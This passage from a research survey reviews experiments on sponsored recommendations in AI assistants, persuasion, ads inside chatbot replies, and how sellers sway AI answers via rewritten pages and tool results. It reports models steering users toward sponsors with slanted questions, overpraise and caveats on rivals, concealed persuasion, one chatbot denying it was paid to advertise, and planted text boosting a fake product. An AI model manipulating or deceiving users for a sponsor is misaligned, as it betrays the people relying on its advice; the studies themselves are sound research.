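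In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time when told to serve only the customer, 35% when told to weigh the customer and the website equally, and 47% when told to serve only the website. In another flight experiment, Wu and colleagues found a similar order for most models, but almost any instruction about whose interests to serve made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini favour sponsors more. These two models often favoured sponsors over 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. An operator who tells a model to put the customer first therefore needs to test whether the instruction works.

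### Choosing which question to ask

A shopping assistant can steer a user before it recommends anything, as in the earlier example of the question about a ten-year guarantee. Li tested this with simulated shoppers in September 2026.

In one of Li's examples, headphones A and B have scores out of ten for three qualities. A scores 4 for comfort, 6 for battery life and 9 for a third quality. B scores 10, 6 and 4, and costs slightly more. Suppose B's maker is the sponsor, and the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. This can only help B, because B is more comfortable and the batteries are equally good. The question leaves out the third quality, where A is far better.

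One shopper weights the three qualities at 68%, 22% and 10%, and another weights them at 22%, 68% and 10%. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender picks B for both. B is the better choice for the second shopper, for whom it scores 0.80 on Li's scale and A scores 0.53. The first shopper would have been better off with A, which scores 0.76 for them, compared with 0.52 for B.

In the main experiment, GPT-6 Sol asked the questions, and a separate recommender that was not told who the sponsor was chose the product. When the questions were neutral, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. The rate did not change when GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform would benefit from one product but was still instructed to be helpful. It rose to 70% when Li instructed the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. The shopper was worse off in 12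 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

Li's shoppers had invented preferences, and all the product categories followed the same pattern, so the 30-point increase is weak evidence about real shops. The experiment is more useful as a warning to auditors, who would miss this kind of steering if they checked only whether the final advice follows from what the user said. A judge model looked at 20 of the recommendations that followed slanted questions and found all of them consistent with the shopper's answers.

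### Whether the models were merely obeying

Many readers of the flight experiment objected that the model had only followed its instructions to favour sponsors. The travel writer Gary Leff makes this case in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. He sees instruction-following as good for AI safety, and says the test provides no evidence that ChatGPT or its competitors steer their actual users. He also points out that the cheapest flight is not always the best.

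His last point cannot explain the results, because sponsors were chosen at random, so the better airline was equally likely to be the sponsor or the rival. The objection about obedience is more serious. A luggage shop that rents a model needs it to follow instructions, and shops have long asked their staff to promote certain brands.

Wu and colleagues answer that the instructions were suggestions, and that Claude 4.5 Opus shows a model can decline harmful ones. Given the same prompt as the other models in the payday loan test, it almost never suggested a lender. The prompt's wording supports their reply. It called for promotion only when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so it did not force a model to suggest a payday loan to someone who had just gambled away their savings. GPT-5.1's behaviour when told to serve only the customer is also hard to describe as obedience, although its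 prompt still contained the conflicting request to favour sponsors.

Obedience is still a good explanation for much of what the models did in the flight test, and it fits the finding that the size of the commission did not affect their behaviour. But if models obey such requests, a website's owner can sell recommendations by writing one sentence that the customer will never see. Wu and colleagues therefore want websites, as well as the developers of the models, to be accountable for what their assistants recommend.

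### Ads without an instruction to promote them

Later experiments did not tell the model to favour a sponsor. In *CAVEAT* (2026), an AI agent shopped on a simulated website that placed some products in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the search results. With these slots, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting bought the best product in 63.3% of purchases, down from 100% without them. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot increased its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. The slot changed both the product's label and its position, so the agent may have responded to the position alone.

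Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 medical cases written by doctors. They placed a real, clearly labelled drug ad just before some of the questions. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of replies with the ad and 35% without it. The ad described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it, according to the French-language article *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), so simple obedience cannot explain the result.

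The effect was more than 20 points for each of the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. The ads mostly shifted choices between suitable treatments, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A doctor who checked a reply influenced by an ad might therefore find nothing wrong with it. When the researchers asked the models for written explanations, only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the ad.

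These experiments do not show that ads change ChatGPT's answers. In each of them, the model that gave the advice or bought the product had the sponsor's material in its input. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of the system that writes the answers, and an ad that never reaches the model cannot influence it in this way. This separation has to exist inside the software, because putting a box around the ad on the user's screen does not change what the model receives. It is harder to maintain over a whole conversation. If a user sees an ad for a suitcase and asks ChatGPT whether it is any good, the model needs some information about the suitcase, which the seller may have written.

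The flight experiment applies more directly to businesses that write their own system prompts, such as travel sites and online shops, and to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which are designed to represent an advertiser. Wu and colleagues used only prompts to influence the models, so their results do not cover models trained to favour sponsors.

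## What sponsored answers do to users' choices

Many models will favour a sponsor when an operator asks them to, but this changes what people buy only if people follow the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people do in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books.

### An experiment with e-books

The researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026, registering their predictions and planned analysis before each one. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, averaging $7.40 each, and picked one to receive afterwards. Software randomly chose a fifth of the titles each person saw to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

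Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement:** a search page with ten results, where two unlabelled sponsored books came first.
- **Chat with placement:** an assistant that recommended books in a row the user could swipe through. The sponsored ones came first, with neutral descriptions.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the same layout, but the model had instructions to persuade users to choose sponsored books.
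- **Persuasion with labels:** the same instructions, plus a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products.
- **Concealed persuasion:** instructions to persuade users without letting them notice.

The assistant ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b), and the results did not differ significantly between them.

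| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Change after learning about the sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
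| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chat that listed sponsored books first raised the share of people who chose one by 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the model to be persuasive raised the share by another 34.4 points. The two chats had the same layout and placed sponsored books in the same position, so this second increase came from what the model wrote.

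Position may still have had some effect. The 26.8% in the chat with placement is clearly above the 20% expected by chance, and the true figure could be anywhere from 4 points below search to 13 points above it. Participants could easily look at every book in the short row, so position might matter more if an assistant listed twenty products, or named one and mentioned the others only when asked.

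Concealing the persuasion lost the sponsors about a third of their choices, but they still did half as well again as with placement alone.

### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero.

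The average score is therefore the share of participants who reported bias multiplied by the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. In the chat with persuasion, 22.3% of participants reported bias and an average of 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a score of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). Most people did not notice the steering, but those who did could usually tell which books it favoured. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, little better than guessing. Some of them may simply have been suspicious of online shops.

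The 35.1% score in the version with labels is harder to interpret, because those participants had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the assistant argued. Alternatively, some participants may not have regarded promotion as bias when the shop had openly announced it. In that case, the score understates how many of them recognized the promotion.

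### Whether people valued the books they chose

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. In each version, between 30% and 39% of participants kept the book, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely persuaded people, because those talked into a book they did not want should have been more likely to exchange it.

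The test is too weak to settle this. In every version, most people gave up their book for $1, and the differences between versions were uncertain by about nine points either way. The figures also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book. And since nobody had read their book yet, keeping it shows that the description appealed to them, but not that the book suited them.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions. Only a minority had kept their book before the reveal, so the proportional fall was larger. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept theirs after the chat with persuasion, 26, or about one in six, now took the money, while five others switched from the money to the book. The fall was just as large among people who had seen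 labels throughout, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation afterwards that they had not learned from the labels.

Participants rated their overall experience at an average of 4.16 out of 5 for both the neutral chat and the persuasive chat, compared with 3.85 for the search page. A firm that looked only at these ratings could not tell which assistant was steering its users.

### What the models wrote

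Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven persuasive techniques in the conversations and compared how often models used them for sponsored and unsponsored books. In the chat with persuasion, praise stronger than the catalogue justified was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. Models also more often tied sponsored books to the user's stated tastes (by 65 points) and made claims about their reputation that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (by 43 points). Plainly false claims were rare, with a difference of only 3 points.

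Models also made the alternatives less attractive. They attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Caveats about unsponsored books had the strongest link with users' choices. When a model raised caveats about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one, the user was about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated both alike, with the other techniques held equal. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the user's tastes. Models used strong praise for sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so the researchers could not tell how much it contributed. They also let the models choose their techniques instead of assigning them at random, so the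 links may partly reflect differences between users. For example, a hesitant user might have prompted more caveats and also have been easier to persuade.

An assistant could do the same with the two suitcases by describing the sponsored hard case at length and saying only that the soft one's zip might break.

Labels made almost no difference to what the models wrote. Occasionally a model even presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of quality.

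### Limits of the book experiment

The experiment shows that people's choices changed but not that they were worse off, because taste matters a great deal and a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable as the one it displaced. Choosing a free e-book also carries little risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would have paid twice as much for a sponsored flight, which many models recommended in the airline ticket experiments. Buyers may resist sponsored recommendations more when they can compare prices, or rely on the assistant more when they know little about the product.

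The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed an ordinary protection against bad advice. Each person shopped only once, so we do not know whether people would become warier with experience or trust the assistant more. The sponsored books were chosen at random, while real advertisers try to target people likely to want their products. Better targeting could make persuasion more effective, but it could also help more people get something they like.

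Most importantly, the models promoted the sponsored books because the researchers told them to. The 61.2% figure estimates what an operator could achieve with such an instruction, and does not measure how many operators give one. OpenAI's labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers are closer to the chat with placement, where sponsorship had little effect, although the sponsored books in the experiment were among the assistant's own recommendations. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents could be closer to the chat with persuasion, because they speak for an advertiser.

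One of the researchers, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, won a research grant from eBay in November 2025. According to the paper, eBay had no role in the study and paid out none of the grant money during it.

### Ads inside ordinary replies

Most conversations with an assistant are not about shopping, and *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied ads placed in such conversations. The researchers told 179 American participants that they were assessing a chatbot's personality, and gave them tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Software identified the topic of each conversation, picked one of ten products linked to that topic, and had the model work it into the reply. The software also used the conversation to build a profile of the user and tailor the ads.

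About a third of the participants saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and the rest saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Within each group, about half used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5.

Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of the 58 participants shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. People rated GPT-4o's replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than its ad-free replies, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for references. They rated its replies with labelled ads lower. These comparisons are rough because each combination of model and version had only about 30 users.

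Opinions became more hostile once the researchers mentioned advertising. Participants called the ads manipulative and intrusive, and 22 said the ads or product placement had reduced their trust in the chatbot. Unlabelled ads can therefore get good user ratings because people have not recognised them, and a firm's ratings may fall if it labels the ads clearly, even if the advice stays the same.

About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them, far more than clicked on the link. Asking did not reliably get a true answer. One participant reported that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise. Another found that the chatbot had promoted the design tool Canva in the cover letter it wrote for them. If they had sent the letter, the employer would have read the ad without seeing a label.

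Tang and colleagues put an ad in every reply that was even loosely related to a product. A commercial assistant might show fewer ads, which would annoy people less but could also make the ads harder to spot. The study measured what people noticed and thought, not whether they bought more of the advertised products.

### What a label would have to tell people

Tang and colleagues' label was easy to miss, but the prominent labels in the book experiment still made little difference. Another experiment suggests that the content of the disclosure matters. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy, and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

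Support rose by an average of 12.6 points in the group that saw no label and 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label made little difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group without a label later remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which specified the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and that it should hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. The chatbot was the same for everyone, so the difference came from what people knew about it. Those who had read the instructions mentally argued back more, but they did not end the conversation early.

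The labels in the book experiment had a smaller effect than this. Persuasive wording had raised the sponsored share by 34 points, so halving that effect would have lowered the share by 17. The labels and warning lowered it by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 15. One possible reason is that the book buyers learned only that the chatbot would promote some products, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read exactly what it was trying to do and that it would hide this. But disclosure may also affect opinions about policy differently from choices of books, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test which part of their disclosure worked.

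Firms have little commercial reason to adopt the more effective disclosure. People who saw it were harder to persuade, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The effect might fade once users had seen many such notices. Since the operator would write the notice, it would protect users only if someone could check it against the real instructions.

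People may also trust an assistant less and still follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about an assistant's tendency to agree with its users, with 2,610 participants. The two warnings that described the problem slightly lowered trust in the assistant, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people.

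Labels can also change the best place to put an ad. Ai and colleagues asked people which ad position they preferred and which ad they would be more likely to click on. Ads at the end of the reply scored highest for clicks, both with a label (0.369) and without one (0.325), where 0.25 is average. Without a label, readers most liked ads placed late in the answer, but that position scored only 0.199 for clicks, so a firm would have to choose between preference and clicks. With a label, the end was best for both. A firm that labels its ads may therefore have little to gain from putting them inside the answer. These were survey responses, however, and real clicks could differ.

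### What is known about real ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's ads carry labels and appear after the answer, the position that did best in that survey. Some advertisers reported early click rates of around 0.91%, compared with an average of 6.4% for Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust in AI search could drop with ads, survey shows*. This is not a controlled comparison, and people often search Google for a particular shop or product, so the lower rate in ChatGPT does not prove that users distrust its ads.

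In March 2026, about six weeks after it began testing ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few users dismissed the ads. This is some evidence that the ads did not drive people away. An outsider would need to know which questions OpenAI asked, whom it asked and how large a change it could have detected to judge how strong that evidence is.

Even a reliable measure of trust would not show whether the ads influenced people's choices. In the book experiment, people rated an assistant that steered them as highly as one that did not, and in Tang and colleagues' study, many people did not recognise the ads. Stable trust could mean ChatGPT's ads are harmless, or that users barely notice them.

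Outside researchers have so far learned more about which ads appear than about what people do after seeing them. Friedler and colleagues used simulated accounts, so they could not observe what real users buy. OpenAI could measure this by randomly showing ads to some users and not others, then comparing the two groups' purchases and satisfaction some months later.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Persuasion can also affect whether an answer is true. The largest study of this, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people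 who had no such conversation.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

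The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
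|---|---|---|
| Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use facts and evidence | Raised it more than any other strategy | Fell from 78% to 62% |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, with open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |

For the third change, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each draft reply would move the user's opinion. It scored at least 12 drafts at every turn, and the user saw the one with the highest score. A firm does something similar when it keeps whichever version of its assistant brings the most clicks, and either process can lead to false claims without anyone asking for them.

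The researchers also estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. Conversations in the experiments averaged 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The user would therefore encounter between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one (22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6, compared with 5.6 × 0.16 = 0.9).

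The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model persuades by making many claims, and gets more of them wrong as it tries to add further support.

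If that is right, a firm could avoid some of the loss of accuracy by checking claims before users see them. Other results show that more persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among models given the same training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were.

The accuracy figures come from models more than a year old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But the method of persuasion still works. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same instructions to use facts and evidence, and it moved opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no label. They had, however, picked issues on which people had proved relatively easy to persuade.

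It is less certain that selling products would reduce accuracy in the same way. In the book experiment, models wrote more about sponsored books but in a less analytical style, and they rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue. There are more facts to get wrong about a suitcase than about a novel, such as its weight, guarantee and repair record, so an assistant that tries to persuade by listing facts would have more chances to make mistakes. Salvi and colleagues did not test such products.

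## How sellers and other outsiders influence AI answers

A suitcase maker can change what ChatGPT tells people about suitcases without paying OpenAI, because ChatGPT writes many of its answers from web pages and the maker controls some of those pages. Qiu and Mei distinguish this influence from paid advertising and from a platform favouring its own products. The three can look alike to the user, but they need different remedies. Disclosure suits paid advertising and antitrust law suits self-favouring, while manipulation by outsiders is a security problem for the platform.

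### From a web page to a sentence in the answer

When a user asks which cabin suitcase to buy, the model first writes its own search queries. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced this process by putting 80 questions to ChatGPT 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT sent an average of 1.45 queries per answer, none of which repeated the user's question word for word. It retrieved about 23 main pages and cited 6.5, counting supporting pages grouped under a cited source. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 Thinking sent nearly 12 queries and retrieved about 74 pages, but cited only 7.8.

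Chance has a large effect on which pages an AI model finds. Of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant found for a question, 44.5% turned up in only one of the 20 runs.

The model then picks passages from the retrieved pages. It received an extract of at least 500 characters from 16.9% of the pages it cited, compared with 1.9% of those it didn't, though Jiang and colleagues warn that length may simply reflect the type of website. In one of the 45 studies that Martinez (2026) reviewed in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, models given conflicting sources favoured pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone. A luggage maker could exploit this with a page headed "Are hard suitcases better for frequent flyers?"

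A model can also name a brand without finding a page about it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found no supporting page for 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions. When they gave models identical product facts and varied only the brand names, the rankings changed. A famous luggage maker therefore has an advantage that a small competitor cannot remove by editing its own website.

### The first experiments with rewritten pages

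Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing web pages or product descriptions so that AI answers mention them more often or more favourably. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023). They collected 10,000 questions with the top five Google results for each, and had GPT-3.5 write answers from those five pages. Another model rewrote one of the pages in nine ways: adding quotations, statistics or references; making the text more fluent, simpler or more authoritative; or inserting keywords, unusual words or technical terms.

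The main measure was the page's share of the words in the answer, with later sentences counting for less. An unedited page had a share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that five equal pages would each get. The share rose to 27.2% with added quotations, 25.2% with added statistics and 24.6% with added references. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old tactic for ranking higher in search engines, lowered it to 17.7%.

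Marketers often quote the paper's gain of "up to 40%", which is the rise from 19.3% to 27.2% (27.2/19.3 ≈ 1.41). Martinez points out that this does not mean 40% more visitors or a 40% better chance that an assistant will find the page. On Perplexity, adding quotations raised the share by about a fifth, but the researchers again supplied the pages themselves.

Because the pages' shares of visibility always add up to 100%, one page could gain only if another lost. When all five pages added references, the lowest-ranked page gained 115% and the top one lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this as an opportunity for small businesses. However, the method did little to ensure that the additions were true. In one example, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into a page about robots and jobs without a source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

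### Whether rewriting works on current systems

The 2023 experiments covered only the last step of a longer process:

chance of a citation = chance that the assistant searches × chance that it retrieves the page × chance that it cites a retrieved page

Suppose an assistant runs a search to answer half of all questions, retrieves a luggage maker's page in 30% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the time it retrieves it. The assistant then cites the page in 3.0% of answers (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2). If rewriting the page raises the citation rate to 28% but lowers the retrieval rate to 20%, the assistant cites it in only 2.8% of answers (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.28).

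Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that included the retrieval step and used 171,003 documents. In that test, rewriting only the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and reduced final citations by 6%.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most methods of rewriting web pages largely ineffective. By Martinez's count, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant gain. Moving a page higher in the list that the model receives worked much better. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more websites adopted the same method.

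Chen and Koudas examined 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days in 2026, mostly to questions about American home internet services. They used small models through the firms' programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions, which generative engine optimization (GEO) consultants often recommend, received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. But among pages on the same website, those with a block received 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could have been due to chance. Popular websites use these blocks more often, and assistants cite those websites more for other reasons.

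Among pages on the same website, those that closely matched the questions people asked still had more citations. A page whose best paragraph matched a question better by one standard deviation had 15.5% more. All the measured page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, while which pages its search retrieved explained 32%.

A high position in the search results may do less to get a page cited than it seems to. *CITECHOICE* (2026) swapped the positions of pages before the model received them. In exploratory tests, first place raised a page's chance of being cited by 16 percentage points, but a follow-up with 56 new pairs of pages found effects near zero.

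Evidence about visits and sales is weaker still. In a study that Martinez describes, a website's operators rewrote some of its pages, and its visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold. Visits to the unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. The researchers estimated that the rewriting multiplied visits by 1.8, but a stricter check could not rule out chance.

### Comparison with search engine optimisation

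Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the older practice of adapting websites to rank higher in Google and similar engines. In both search results and AI answers, websites compete for limited space and have to guess at a ranking system they cannot see. Some SEO methods may also work for AI answers. Chen and Koudas found that AI systems, especially Gemini, cited pages more often when many other websites linked to them. However, they measured the links afterwards, so they cannot tell whether the links or the citations came first.

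A shop owner can check her Google ranking with one search, but she doesn't know which search queries ChatGPT will write, and its answer next month may use different pages. In research that Martinez reviewed, only 18% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. More than half the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten unpaid results, so appearing in one does not guarantee appearing in the other.

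Sellers also have to influence different pages for different assistants. In Chen and Koudas' main data, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' own websites, where a provider can write what it likes. For Gemini, 83% went to third parties, and Reddit accounted for 13%. A provider that wants favorable answers from Gemini needs praise from customers and reviewers, or has to fake it.

### How sellers can influence shopping agents

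A shopping agent chooses a product on the user's behalf and may also buy it, so a seller who sways the agent has less need to persuade the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", the shop's own recommendation.

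In their statistical model, each change multiplies the odds that an agent will choose the product. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" multiplies those odds by about 2.9. The table shows the resulting chances for a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
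| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a product with the "Overall Pick" tag could cost 138% more and still sell as often as it would without the tag. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted the advantage from products in the bottom row to those in the top row, so a seller could gain or lose sales even if nothing in the shop changed.

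The researchers also had a model rewrite one product's description in each category. They gave the model information on how well the competing products sold and instructed it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised the share of an iPhone cover by 23.6 points. Only one seller rewrote its description at a time, so the gains might shrink if all sellers did, as happened in *C-SEO Bench*.

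These models are now old, but Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues reported effects in the same direction for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in a later poster with the same title. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models over 7,000 shopping sessions and found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when reasoning effort was low. A firm that saves money by giving free users less reasoning may therefore make their agents' choices depend more on the order in which a shop lists its products.

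The penalty for a "Sponsored" tag does not necessarily contradict *CAVEAT*. Sponsored slots in *CAVEAT* also moved products near the top of the page, while Allouah and colleagues assigned tags and positions separately. An advertiser may gain more from the position than it loses from the tag.

### Ads that arrive through an agent's tools

Agents also use outside software, known as tools, to look up products or prices. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for passing requests and results between a model and a tool. The operator of a luggage search tool could charge a seller to list its suitcase first, and the firm that runs the assistant would earn nothing.

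Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for such ads in November 2026. Of the 101,363 openly accessible tool servers they reached, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of these returned ads when sent test queries. They also examined 122,656 tool packages that run on a user's computer and found 52 that served ads. These are minimum figures, since nearly 160,000 other servers required a login.

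Although 173 ad networks offer to place ads in AI products, operators inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers. Most of those ads were affiliate links. Many tools matched ads to the request. Repeating a query produced almost the same ads, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the query's purpose, for instance by asking to buy something online, reduced the overlap by 0.40.

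Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label. The researchers also checked whether each ad named the advertiser, gave a reason for its selection, stated the commercial relationship and stood apart from unpaid results. They found that 42% of the ads had no label and did none of these things. About 65% of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the operator's own website.

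Pouryousef and colleagues recorded what the tools returned, but did not test how agents responded to the ads. Other experiments suggest that the effect of ads depends on the model. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found that promotional text from a search tool improved a product's ranking with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had little effect or a slightly negative one with some other models. Agents are cautious about sponsored products, but this helps little when nine in ten ads have no label.

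Even if the tool labels an ad, the user will not know unless the model mentions the label. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard set of fields for every paid result, including the advertiser and the link's destination. The app could show these fields directly to the user, whatever the model wrote.

### Why the platform's interests are mixed

A firm that runs an assistant has a reason to keep manipulative pages out of its answers, because bad answers may drive users away. If it sells ads, it also has a reason to exclude pages that are merely promotional, since a luggage maker that appears in answers for free has less need to buy an ad. Both motives favour removing spam, but they conflict when a seller's page is honest and useful, because including it would improve the answer but might lose the firm an ad sale.

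Experiments show that manipulation can make answers worse. In one that Martinez describes, researchers planted text that raised the recommendation rate of a nonexistent camera from 34% to 59%. The products they tested have since changed, and the experiment does not show how often such tricks reach real users. Martinez also warns that a strict filter for manipulative text could penalise small firms that describe their products honestly, while a loose one would favour whoever can publish the most pages.

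There is much less evidence that sellers buy ads because they cannot get unpaid mentions. Unpaid mentions are worth having. Qiu and Mei cite an analysis of 973 online shops in which unpaid visits from ChatGPT led to purchases more often than visits from paid social media ads. But this doesn't show that a shop would buy ads to replace lost mentions. The closest precedent is Google's decision in 2012 to charge American shops for product listings that had been free.

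An assistant may also leave out many sellers even without a filter. In another study from Martinez's review, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of 112 startups' products by name, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about that kind of product. These startups have good reason to buy ads, and some users might welcome them, as search engine users seem to have welcomed ads from newer businesses.

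OpenAI could directly test whether losing mentions in ChatGPT's answers affects how much sellers spend on ads. When a change to its search system removes some sellers from the answers, OpenAI could compare their later ad spending with that of similar sellers who kept their mentions. Outsiders can track the mentions, but only OpenAI has the full record of who bought ads.

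## When accurate answers pay and when they do not

Sellers can influence AI answers from outside, but the firm that runs the assistant decides how hard to resist them, how much to spend on accuracy, and whether to take money for recommending one product over another. Economists have long studied similar choices by doctors, financial advisers, newspapers and search engines, and in 2026 several of them published economic models of AI assistants.

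### A simple test for steering

Suppose an assistant earns a commission if it recommends a suitcase that suits the user less well, and nothing if it recommends the better one. Steering her to the worse suitcase pays if

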